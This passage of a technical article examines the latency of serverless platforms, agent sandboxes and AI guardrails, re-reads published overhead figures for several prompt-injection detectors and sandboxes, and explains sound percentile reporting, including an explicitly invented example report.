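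The warm share depends heavily on how often calls are cold. During the test, the cold-start rate ranged from 0.01% on Google to 6.0% on Cloudflare. Cloudflare's cold starts add almost no delay, because it identifies which function a client is calling during setup of the encrypted connection and can start it before the request arrives. If cold calls on Cloudflare were no slower than warm ones, the warm share would be 94% at every percentile.

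The spread of cold-start times only partly explains whether the slowest calls are cold. On Oracle's x86 processors, where cold starts varied widely, nearly all of the slowest calls were cold. On its ARM processors, cold starts were even slower and more variable, but most of the slowest calls were warm. A smaller share of calls were cold on ARM (1.5%, compared with 3.6% on x86), and the warm calls had a longer tail.

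Gustafsson and colleagues also checked eleven older public datasets, four of which contained the data they needed. In a 2020 test of Lambda under changing load, the share of warm calls rose from 35.9% at P99.05 to 87.5% at P99.9. But in a 2023 test of Google's previous platform, where 52.7% of calls were cold, the slowest fifth included no warm calls. When cold starts are that common, reducing them is clearly the first priority.

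### What can slow a warm call

Because the functions were empty, the delay must come from the platform or the network. Gustafsson and colleagues attribute it to platform overhead, such as request routing, and suggest that heavy load across a whole platform slows warm calls at certain hours. Lambda's P99.99 was worst at about 10 to 12 in the morning UTC, and Google's at about 3. But 192 calls spread over 24 hours is only about eight per hour, and Deno Deploy has about one per hour, so a single bad incident could produce an apparent daily pattern.

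Schirmer and colleagues describe several features of individual platforms that could slow a warm call:

- Oracle sends all calls for a function to the same machine and tries another only if the first refuses. Warm P99 reached 811 ms on ARM. Schirmer and colleagues suspect overloaded machines, because a flaw in the platform's design should have affected x86 equally.
- Fly.io's smallest instances can use a processor for 5 ms in every 80 ms, although they can save up unused time. A function that exhausts its share has to wait. This could explain delays of tens of milliseconds, but a 6.5-second delay would span about 81 of these periods and require some 400 ms of computation, far more than an empty function should need.
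- Google's median rose by about 20% for nearly two weeks. That is only about 8 ms, so it can't explain much of the tail.

Some calls that count as warm may also have waited for a cold start. If two calls arrive while an instance is starting, the first sets the variable in its memory, so the second finds it set and counts as warm. This could have happened on Fly.io, where JavaScript functions took around 3 seconds to start in one test, the same as the interval between calls. Faster cold starts would shorten these delays too.

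The study can rule out customer code as the cause of the slow requests, but it can't separate the effects of the network, the router, the scheduler and the machine that runs the function. The data include each function's start time, but Schirmer and colleagues relied on the client's measurements because the client's clock and the function's clock may differ. A small clock error wouldn't matter for a delay of several seconds, so the start times might at least show whether the delay came before or after the function started.

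*Let's Trace It* (Scheuner, Talluri and colleagues, 2022) traced requests step by step through ten realistic applications on AWS and compared warm requests at P99 with the median. Outside services caused most of the slowdown, especially object storage, where applications keep files. In a video-processing application, saving a large file added about 2.4 seconds, roughly 90% of the extra delay. Databases added 35 to 99 ms in the applications that relied on them. Computation accounted for at most a quarter of the slowdown, even in an application that trained a model.

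The *Tremulant* data comes from empty functions, which use no storage, so it can't include storage delays. An agent's sandbox often does use storage, and if it saves a large file to object storage after each tool call, those calls may be slow however long the sandbox has been running. Keeping files on the sandbox's own disk until the end of the task could help more than a larger warm pool.

Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that clients could retry an unusually slow call if they expect it to be warm. But a client can't be sure that it is, and if the call is actually waiting for a cold start, cancelling it throws away the progress. For an agent's tool calls, a retry could also send an email or make a payment twice.

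### What an empty function leaves out

An empty function also has no packages to load, so its cold starts are much shorter than those of many agent sandboxes. Lambda's cold starts took about 0.3 seconds, while Sivaraman and colleagues measured 17.4 seconds for a sandbox whose image had to be downloaded.

This difference can reverse the result. In the example with 1% cold starts, raising the cold-start time from 300 ms to 17.4 seconds makes every call in the slowest 1% a cold start. Eliminating cold starts then cuts P99.99 latency from 17.4 seconds to 2 seconds.

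The platforms least affected by cold starts are poorly suited to general agent code. Cloudflare limits each instance to 128 MB of memory, and Deno Deploy limits each request to 50 ms of processor time. Fastly's functions can't use a file system. A Python script that analyses a large spreadsheet would usually need one of the other four platforms, where the median cold start of an empty function can approach 2 seconds.

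### Rare functions and common requests

Production records show that the importance of cold starts depends heavily on use. *Characterizing Serverless Workloads* (Akbari, Lazreg and colleagues, 2026) compares eight public traces from Alibaba, Azure, Huawei, IBM and Globus, a scientific computing service. In the newer of two Huawei traces, only about 0.02% of requests were cold, but the mean of the individual functions' cold-start rates was consistently above 80%.

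Both figures are correct. Suppose one function receives a million calls, of which 100 are cold, and nine others receive ten calls each, all cold. Then 190 of 1,000,090 requests are cold, or 0.019%, while the average cold-start rate per function is 90%. Huawei's traffic is similarly uneven, with 1% of functions receiving more than 99% of requests. *Serverless Cold Starts and Where to Find Them* reports that timers trigger almost 60% of functions in one Huawei region. Many of these run less than once a minute, and since Huawei removes an instance after one idle minute, they start cold almost every time.

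The length of a cold start varies just as much. Akbari and colleagues give these figures, in seconds:

| Trace | Median | Mean | P95 | P99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, 2021 | 0.86 | 3.85 | 19.2 | 36 |
| Huawei, 2025 | 1.29 | 3.25 | 11 | 36.9 |
| Globus, 2024 | 0.01 | 298.89 | 371.2 | 8,645.8 |

The Globus mean of almost five minutes is about 30,000 times its median. Globus sends tasks to computers that range from single machines to supercomputers. A task begins almost immediately if a machine is ready, but otherwise its "cold start" can include hours in a supercomputer's queue. The slowest 1% of starts took at least 8,645.8 seconds each, so they contribute at least 86 seconds to the mean. These figures are a poor guide to how long a commercial sandbox takes to start.

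Agent sandboxes often need their own images, so the overall median cold starts of 0.86 and 1.29 seconds are probably too low for them. Custom containers, in which customers supply their own image, are a more useful comparison. Their median cold start was about 10 seconds at Huawei and 30 seconds at Alibaba, because the platforms keep no ready-made pools for them. Standard Python environments took about one second.

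IBM's trace shows why counting cold starts can understate their effect. At most about 0.01% of its requests caused a cold start, partly because more than half of the workloads always kept at least one instance running. The platform's overhead had a median of 1 ms, a P95 of 2 ms and a P99 of 7 ms, but a mean of 40 ms. The fastest 99% of requests contribute at most about 2 ms to that mean, so the slowest 1% must average about 3.8 seconds.

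If each cold start delayed only one request, cold starts would have to last more than six minutes on average to account for this, so slow warm calls would be the more likely cause. But an IBM instance can serve 100 requests at once by default, so up to 100 might wait for the same new instance. In that case, cold starts of about 4 seconds would be enough. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

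### How often the sandbox is used

Suppose a warm call takes 10 ms, 0.2% of warm calls stall for a second, and a cold start takes 10 seconds. The cause of the delay at each percentile then depends on how many calls a sandbox serves for each cold start:

| Use | Calls per cold start | P95 | P99 | P99.9 | P99.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tool that runs once an hour | 1 | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
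| An agent session with its own sandbox | 50 | 10 ms | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| A shared tool in steady use | 2,000 | 10 ms | 10 ms | 1 s | 10 s |
| A guardrail in constant use | 100,000 | 10 ms | 10 ms | 1 s | 1 s |

For the hourly tool, cold starts determine even the median. For the guardrail, they don't affect any of these percentiles, so the operator would have to find out why warm calls stall. For the shared tool, warm stalls determine P99.9 and cold starts determine P99.99. This is the opposite order from most platforms in *Tremulant*, because here a cold start takes longer than a stall.

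An agent session can easily have more than one cold start. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines a day of records from three deployed agents, including more than 35,000 sessions of a coding agent. Sessions spent far more time idle, with their state preserved, than running. If the operator shuts down the sandbox during long pauses, a 50-call session with four such pauses has five cold starts instead of one. That makes 10% of calls cold, so P95 latency rises from 10 ms to 10 seconds.

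Keeping the sandbox running avoids this, but in two of the training campaigns that *Sandman* describes, sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model. These waits are part of the task, so shutting the sandbox down during each one would add a cold start to almost every tool call. In one campaign, about 80% of requests for new sandboxes with the same image came less than ten seconds apart within a run, so even a pool that kept a spare sandbox for only ten seconds could serve many of them.

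By contrast, a guardrail that checks every message rarely goes idle, so a larger warm pool would do little to reduce its tail latency. If it has to answer within a strict time limit, an always-running virtual machine may be the better choice, even where a serverless function has a lower median latency.

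## Published overhead figures re-read, and how to report one

A designer choosing between two guardrails, or between a serverless function and an always-on machine, usually has to rely on overhead figures that someone else measured. Many of these figures support weaker conclusions than they seem to, and simple arithmetic on a paper's own numbers can often show this.

### Percentages of what?

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that copies an agent's working folder before each risky command and restores the copy if the command fails. Yan timed a package installation with and without the sandbox. The average time rose from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds with the sandbox, a difference of 1.82 seconds that the paper reports as a 14.5% overhead.

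The overhead is 39% of the original 4.69 seconds, or 28% of the new total. To get 14.5%, Yan would have had to divide by about 12.55 seconds, a time that doesn't appear in the paper. It might be the length of a whole agent step, including the model's reply, but that is a guess.

The percentage would be of little use even if it were right. Copying the 250 MB folder takes most of the extra time, so the delay depends on the size of the folder and hardly at all on the command. A file edit that normally takes 0.05 seconds would take almost 1.9, or 37 times as long. With a 2.5 GB folder, every risky command would take about 18 seconds longer if copying time grows in proportion. Another developer can use the figure "about 1.8 seconds per risky command with a 250 MB folder", although it is approximate because Yan doesn't say how many installations the averages cover.

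Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, give two percentages for nearly the same delay, and both are correct. Airlock runs an agent in one virtual machine and the software that checks its file and network access in another, so an agent that takes over its own machine still can't switch off the checks. They ran 12 tasks six times each, with and without the second machine:

| Mean per task | One machine | Airlock | Change |
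| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local system time | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Model calls | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 s | 5.5 s | +28% |
| End to end | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |

The overhead is 33% on local work, such as running commands and reading files, but a user of these tasks would notice only 7% because the total time includes waiting for this model to reply. An agent that spends most of its time running test suites on its own machine would have an overhead closer to 33%.

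Airlock caused only part of each increase. The rest came from the agent taking different steps from run to run. With Airlock, it averaged 4% more steps and each step took 28% more system time, so system time per task rose by 33%. On disk-heavy tasks, the agent happened to take fewer steps with Airlock and finished 4% sooner, although system time rose by 8%. On network-heavy tasks, it took 19% more steps, so a 32% increase in system time per step became a 57% increase per task. If the agent had taken the original 10.1 steps with Airlock too, Airlock would have added about 4.3 seconds, or 5% of the original end-to-end time.

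The timings start after an unmeasured warm-up request and exclude set-up, so they don't cover cold starts. They also exclude an optional audit log that Airlock stores with an outside service. With the log, each new encrypted connection waits an average of 259 ms, and a task opens an average of 14.6 connections, so the log adds 3.8 seconds per task. Abdollahi and colleagues report this as a 4% overhead relative to Airlock without the log. Relative to the single machine, Airlock and the log together add 11%.

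### Numbers that nobody waits for

Goehausen and Sousa rank Gate first among prompt-injection detectors because its mean delay, 104 ms, is the lowest. Their figure for the closest rival, Lakera Guard, is 140 ms, the average of six figures from other papers that range from 51 to 305 ms. Those papers don't state which statistic they report, though Goehausen and Sousa think it is probably the mean. If the figures are medians, they should be compared with Gate's median of 53 ms, which widens Gate's lead. If they are P95s, they should be compared with Gate's P95 of 571 ms, which makes Lakera Guard about four times as fast. The other papers also used different hardware and prompts. The only safe conclusion is that Gate is faster than Rebuff, whose two figures are 18 and 29 seconds, while the slowest request in Gate's results took 699 ms.

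Gate's own extreme percentiles have another weakness. Goehausen and Sousa built the distribution by combining separately measured stage times, so no combined request can be slower than the sum of the slowest measured stages. Drawing a million combinations would make the P99.9 of 685 ms look very precise, but it would add no information about delays that the original measurements missed.

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports 37 ms per text and warns against reading it as a delay. The detector handles 32 texts at a time, and 37 ms is the batch's running time, about 1.2 seconds, divided by 32. For a single text, the median latency is 404 ms and P95 is 513 ms, or 293 and 370 ms with faster serving software. The 37 ms figure is useful for deciding how many GPUs to rent, but the median wait for a single text is about 8 to 11 times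 as long.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tabulates the median and P95 latency of each of six components and of the whole framework. The framework's P95, 97.4 ms, is exactly the sum of the six component P95s, so it was almost certainly calculated rather than measured. By the theorem of Zhang and colleagues described earlier, such a sum is guaranteed to be an upper bound only for the framework's P70, because the six 5% chances of exceeding a component's P95 can add up to 30%. The real P95 may well be lower than 97.4 ms, since six components are rarely all slow at once. But the paper compares the framework with others that stay under 100 ms, and a sum of P95s is not reliable enough to establish a margin of 2.6 ms.

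### How many samples a percentile needs

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes software that checks each of an agent's tool calls against written rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. The mean delay is 0.198 ms and P95 is 0.745 ms. The test had only 14 tool calls, so P95 is also the maximum.

To see how much a small test can reveal, suppose that n requests are independent and that p is the percentile written as a fraction. Each request has a probability p of being no slower than the true percentile. All n are that fast with probability pⁿ, in which case even the slowest sample is too low. To keep this risk at or below 5%, the test needs

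pⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p.

The minimum sample sizes are 59 for P95, 299 for P99 and 2,995 for P99.9. With 299 samples, the slowest is probably above the true P99, but could be far above it.

Here is the same calculation for AgentWall and four other tests described below:

| System | Highest percentile reported | Different requests tested | Chance that the slowest exceeds the true percentile |
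| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentWall | P95 | 14 | 51% |
| Search gate | P99 | 20 | 18% |
| ICAN-Deploy | P99 | 100 | 63% |
| DeFuse | P99 | 200 | 87% |
| CYGNET | P99 | 500 | 99% |

AgentWall's true P95 is about as likely to be above the published figure as below it. Aravind's practical conclusion still holds, because even a P95 of 7 ms would hardly matter when running a tool usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. A larger omission from the timings is the wait for the user's answer in the two of 14 cases where AgentWall asked for approval.

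*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a robot's software without changing the cryptographic identity under which the robot was certified. In 100 simulator observations, the checks before each update took 1.7 ms on average, with a P95 of 3.05 ms and a P99 of 4.06 ms. Qin and colleagues make the stronger claim that the distribution is "tightly-bounded", because P99 is only 2.4 times the mean.

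With 100 values, the reported P99 is the second slowest, which has a 74% chance of being below the true P99 if the values are independent. If one update in 200 took a full second, a test of 100 updates would include none of the slow ones 61% of the time and could produce the same table. The 4.06 ms figure is better evidence about P95. The second slowest of 100 values has a 96% chance of being above the true P95, so Qin and colleagues could have reported with 96% confidence that P95 is no more than 4.06 ms.

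They give a confidence interval only for the mean, 1.52 to 2.01 ms, and their discussion of sample size also concerns the mean. (They state that detecting a 2 ms effect would take 334 updates. The formula and values they print give 4.)

### An interval for a percentile

A percentile can have a confidence interval too, and calculating one requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Let K be the number of samples that are slower than the true percentile. K follows a binomial distribution with mean n(1 − p). The true percentile is below the j-th slowest sample if K is at least j, and it is at or above the k-th slowest if K is less than k. It therefore lies between those two samples with probability

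P(j ≤ K ≤ k − 1) = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = j to k − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n samples. For the P99 of 1,000 samples, K averages 10, and it falls between 4 and 16 with a probability of 96.4%. The true P99 is therefore between the 17th slowest and the 4th slowest sample, with 96.4% confidence.

For a system with a fast path and a slow one, the confidence interval for P99 can be very wide. Suppose 8 of 1,000 requests took the slow path at 500 ms and the rest took 20 ms. The interval runs from the 17th slowest request, at 20 ms, to the 4th slowest, at 500 ms. The sample P99 of 20 ms looks precise, but the true P99 could be on either path.

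A mean and standard deviation cannot replace tail percentiles. *How NOT to measure Latency* (Tene, 2015) shows a system with a mean latency of 0.06 ms, a standard deviation of 0.21 ms and a 99.999th percentile of 38.66 ms. That percentile is about 184 standard deviations above the mean, whereas in a normal distribution it would be less than 4.5 standard deviations above.

### Why MLPerf Automotive chose the 99.9th percentile

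Each additional nine in a percentile requires about ten times as many samples, so the choice of percentile depends partly on how long a test can run. In *MLPerf Automotive*, Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) explain how they chose a percentile for a benchmark of in-car computers. They needed a stricter one than earlier benchmarks had used because driving tasks, such as detecting objects in camera images, can require action within milliseconds in an emergency. But they also wanted companies to be able to finish the test in about a day, and a test that takes one day at the 99.9th percentile (P99.9) would take about ten at P99.99. They settled on P99.9 as strict enough to capture irregular delays.

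A language model that answers passengers' questions was assigned P90 because a late answer endangers nobody. By the same reasoning, a developer could use P90 for a guardrail on casual chat and P99.9 for one that can stop a robot.

Shojaei and colleagues, who used a shared server and expected its tail latency to vary, also repeated some measurements. For one image model, the mean was between 127 and 129 ms in all three runs, while P99 ranged from 133 to 144 ms. A single run would have given almost the right mean, but its P99 could have been several per cent too high or too low.

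### A million measurements of one thing

The sample sizes above apply only if requests are independent, and requests from one test run often aren't, because they share the same machine, network and busy or quiet hour. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and calculates a tiny margin of error from a sample size of a million. The student has observed one run a million times, and treating those observations as independent is called pseudoreplication.

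*CYGNET* (2026) describes a gate that checks database queries written by a language model before they run. The test's 2,500 timings come from 500 queries timed five times each. If complicated queries are slow every time, the slowest 1% of timings, 25 in all, could come from only five queries. The repeats show how much the delay varies for a given query, but they add no information about the range of queries the gate will have to check.

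Krishnamachari's remedy is to reduce each independent run to one number, such as its P99, and calculate the interval from those numbers. The method for percentiles also works here, because each run's P99 is equally likely to fall above or below the median for all possible runs. With six runs, the chance that all six fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, so the lowest and highest enclose that median with 96.9% confidence. With three runs, as in the MLPerf measurements, the confidence is only 75%.

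Krishnamachari also recommends running the baseline and the new system on the same inputs, in random order. If a developer tests without the guardrail in the morning and with it in the afternoon, the difference in latency also includes any change in the network between the two tests.

### The first call

Start-up work can strongly affect the latency figures from a small test. AgentWall's slowest call was also its first. Excluding that call would lower the mean from 0.198 to 0.156 ms and halve P95 to 0.371 ms. Aravind doesn't say whether start-up was the cause.

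*Per-Query Gating of LLM Rerankers for Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) attributes the tail in its latency figures to the first call, when the software was still loading. Its gate is not a safety monitor, but it works like a two-stage check, since it decides which searches need a slow language model. Over 20 queries, one step of the gate had a median of 44.6 ms, a P95 of 262 ms and a P99 of 1,581 ms. If the percentiles come from the usual interpolation between neighbouring values, the first call took about 1,910 ms, the next slowest took about 175 ms, and no call took 262 or 1,581 ms.

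Discarding the first calls avoids this problem but can hide a delay that users will experience. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests DeFuse, a detector that looks for hidden instructions in emails. The test discarded 20 warm-up emails at each email length and timed 200 more. At 100 words, P99 latency was 2.76 ms. That figure is fair for a detector that runs all day, but not for one that starts when an email arrives.

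Gustafsson and colleagues found that many of the slowest serverless calls were warm, and recommend reporting P99.9 and P99.99 separately for cold and warm calls, with the number of samples behind each figure. Readers can then combine the two groups using their own system's cold-start rate, which may be very different from the test's.

### Requests that the test never sent

The simplest way to time a monitor is a loop that sends a request, waits for the reply, records the delay and sends the next request. If the monitor freezes, the loop stops too, so the results omit the requests that real users would have sent during the freeze. Tene calls this coordinated omission, because the test pauses whenever the system under test does and so accidentally leaves out the worst delays.

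Suppose a monitor should receive a request every 100 ms for 100 seconds. It normally replies in 10 ms, but it freezes once for 6 seconds and then clears its backlog at once. A looping test meets the freeze with a single request. Real users would have sent 60 requests during the freeze, with waits of 6.0 seconds, 5.9 seconds and so on down to 0.1:

| How the test sends requests | Recorded | Slow | Mean | P95 | P99 |
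| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After each reply | 941 | 1 | 16 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| On a fixed schedule | 1,000 | 60 | 192 ms | 1.0 s | 5.0 s |

The loop understates P99 by a factor of 500. A larger sample doesn't help, because every additional freeze also contributes only one slow request.

The remedy is to send requests on a schedule and measure each delay from the moment the request was due. *The Cost of Garbage Collection for State Machine Replication* (2024) reports only delays measured in this way, using an option that the developers of YCSB, a database benchmark, added after Tene publicized the problem. The mistake is easy to make even without special testing software. *Coordinated Omission*, a forum post, examines a logging-software test that paused for a fixed time after each call. The fixed pause did not keep the calls on a schedule, because a slow call still postponed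 all the later ones.

However, a loop is the right test for some systems. Brooker (2023) notes that developers can also make the opposite error, testing on a fixed schedule when the real clients wait for each reply. A single agent with its own guard, for example, waits for each verdict. But when thousands of users share a guardrail, new users keep arriving during a freeze. For a shared guard that checks the steps of many agents, a realistic test would start tasks on a schedule and let each task wait for its own verdicts.

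### Requests that the test threw away

A test can also lose its slowest requests after sending them, if the developer drops every request that timed out and calculates percentiles from the rest. The published percentile p is then really percentile p × (1 − d) of all requests, where d is the share dropped. If 1.5% of requests time out, the published "P99" is the P97.5 of all requests.

A better method is to count each timeout as a delay of at least the time limit. If the limit is one second and 1.5% of calls time out, P95 is unaffected, and the correct entry for P99 is "over 1 s".

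In extreme cases, the remaining requests may be too few to show much about latency. Gustafsson and colleagues examined older datasets, including one from a 2020 test of Microsoft's Azure Functions in which more than 95% of requests failed. That dataset showed no large tail, but they advise caution because only four calls were at or beyond P99.9.

Fast failures distort the figures in the other direction. In *CYGNET*, queries that failed a check had a median delay of 0.14 ms, compared with 5.6 ms for the full pipeline, because the gate stops at the first definite fault. If a test includes many bad queries, the overall median will be lower than the delay legitimate users experience. A developer can avoid this by reporting delays for blocked and allowed requests separately.

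### Subtracting one P99 from another

Many developers find the overhead by measuring the whole application with and without the guardrail, then subtracting. This works for the mean, because the difference between two means is always the mean of the differences, but it doesn't work for percentiles.

Suppose 2% of an application's requests take 1,000 ms without a guardrail, and the rest take 100 ms. A guardrail then adds 500 ms to 3% of requests, all of them from the fast group. P99 is 1,000 ms before and after, so the difference between the two P99s is zero despite the slowdown.

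In a second application, 0.8% of requests take 1,000 ms without the guardrail. The guardrail adds 900 ms to another 0.5%. The share of slow requests rises from 0.8% to 1.3%, so P99 jumps from 100 to 1,000 ms:

| Application | P99 without guardrail | P99 with guardrail | Difference | P99 of the added delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms | 0 ms | 500 ms |
| Second | 100 ms | 1,000 ms | 900 ms | 0 ms |

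Of the two columns on the right, the difference shows how much the application's P99 changed, which is useful to someone with a target for the whole application. The P99 of the added delay describes the guardrail itself. To measure it, a developer has to record how much of each request's wait comes from the guardrail, or replay each request with and without the guardrail and subtract the two times before calculating the percentile.

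A published percentile for one part of a system can also be higher than the percentile for the whole. In *CYGNET*, one stage has a P99 of 23.0 ms and the full pipeline has a P99 of 12.0 ms, so subtracting the stage from the total gives a negative delay. If both figures covered the same requests, the stage's P99 couldn't be higher, since no request can spend longer in one stage than in the whole pipeline. The stage's figure may cover only the queries that reached it, or the developers may have timed the stages separately.

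*Per-Query Gating of LLM Rerankers for Multi-Hop Retrieval* reports latency the most cautiously. Its developers measured one step and assumed the language model takes about 1,000 ms, so they make no claim about the whole system's P95. They also removed a graph of total delays from an earlier draft because they had drawn it by hand.

### A model report

The report below avoids these problems. Its monitor and all its figures are invented. The monitor checks each of an office agent's tool calls with a fast classifier and passes those it can't classify confidently to a language model.

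| Item | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| What the delay covers | From sending a tool call to the monitor until the verdict arrives, including network time |
| Test | 12,000 different recorded tasks with 60,000 tool calls, split equally among six days |
| Baseline | The same tasks with the monitor off, with the order of the two versions chosen at random; the model's recorded replies and delays are the same in both |
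| Load | Four tasks start each second on a fixed schedule, which produces about 20 calls a second |
| Escalation rate | 3.0% of calls; 11% of tasks have at least one |
| Cold-start rate | 0.2% of calls; 0.9% of tasks have at least one |
| Timeouts | Limit of 5 s; 18 calls (0.03%) timed out, all of them cold; the agent refused these actions, and the test counts each as 5 s |
| Verdicts later than 1 s | 0.9% of calls |
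| Mean task time | 40.0 s without the monitor, 40.2 s with it (+0.6%) |

The delays that the monitor added are in the next table. The ranges in brackets are the lowest and highest values from the six days:

| | Number | Mean | Median | P95 | P99 | P99.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All calls | 60,000 | 46 ms (43–49) | 12 ms (12–13) | 31 ms (29–33) | 980 ms (930–1,040) | 3.6 s (3.1–4.1) |
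| Warm, not escalated | 58,080 | 14 ms | 12 ms | 25 ms | 36 ms | 60 ms |
| Warm, escalated | 1,800 | 834 ms | 780 ms | 1.3 s | 1.6 s | too few calls |
| Cold | 120 | 3.6 s | 3.6 s | over 5 s | over 5 s | too few calls |
| Whole tasks | 12,000 | 229 ms (215–245) | 68 ms (66–71) | 1.3 s (1.2–1.4) | 2.6 s (2.3–2.9) | over 5 s |

A developer with different traffic can adapt these figures. Slow calls make up 3.2% of the total, so the P95 call takes the fast path. If the developer's agent handles more ambiguous requests and escalates 6% of its calls, P95 will rise from 31 ms to several hundred. Keeping enough spare instances running to prevent cold starts will cut P99.9 from 3.6 seconds to below 2, but P99 will hardly change because most of the calls near it are escalations.

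Without the row for whole tasks, a vendor could truthfully but misleadingly advertise that the monitor adds 31 ms at P95, even though it delays one task in twenty by 1.3 seconds or more. A vendor with room for only one sentence could write, "At 20 calls a second, the monitor adds 12 ms to a typical call, 980 ms at P99, and at least 1.3 seconds to one task in twenty."
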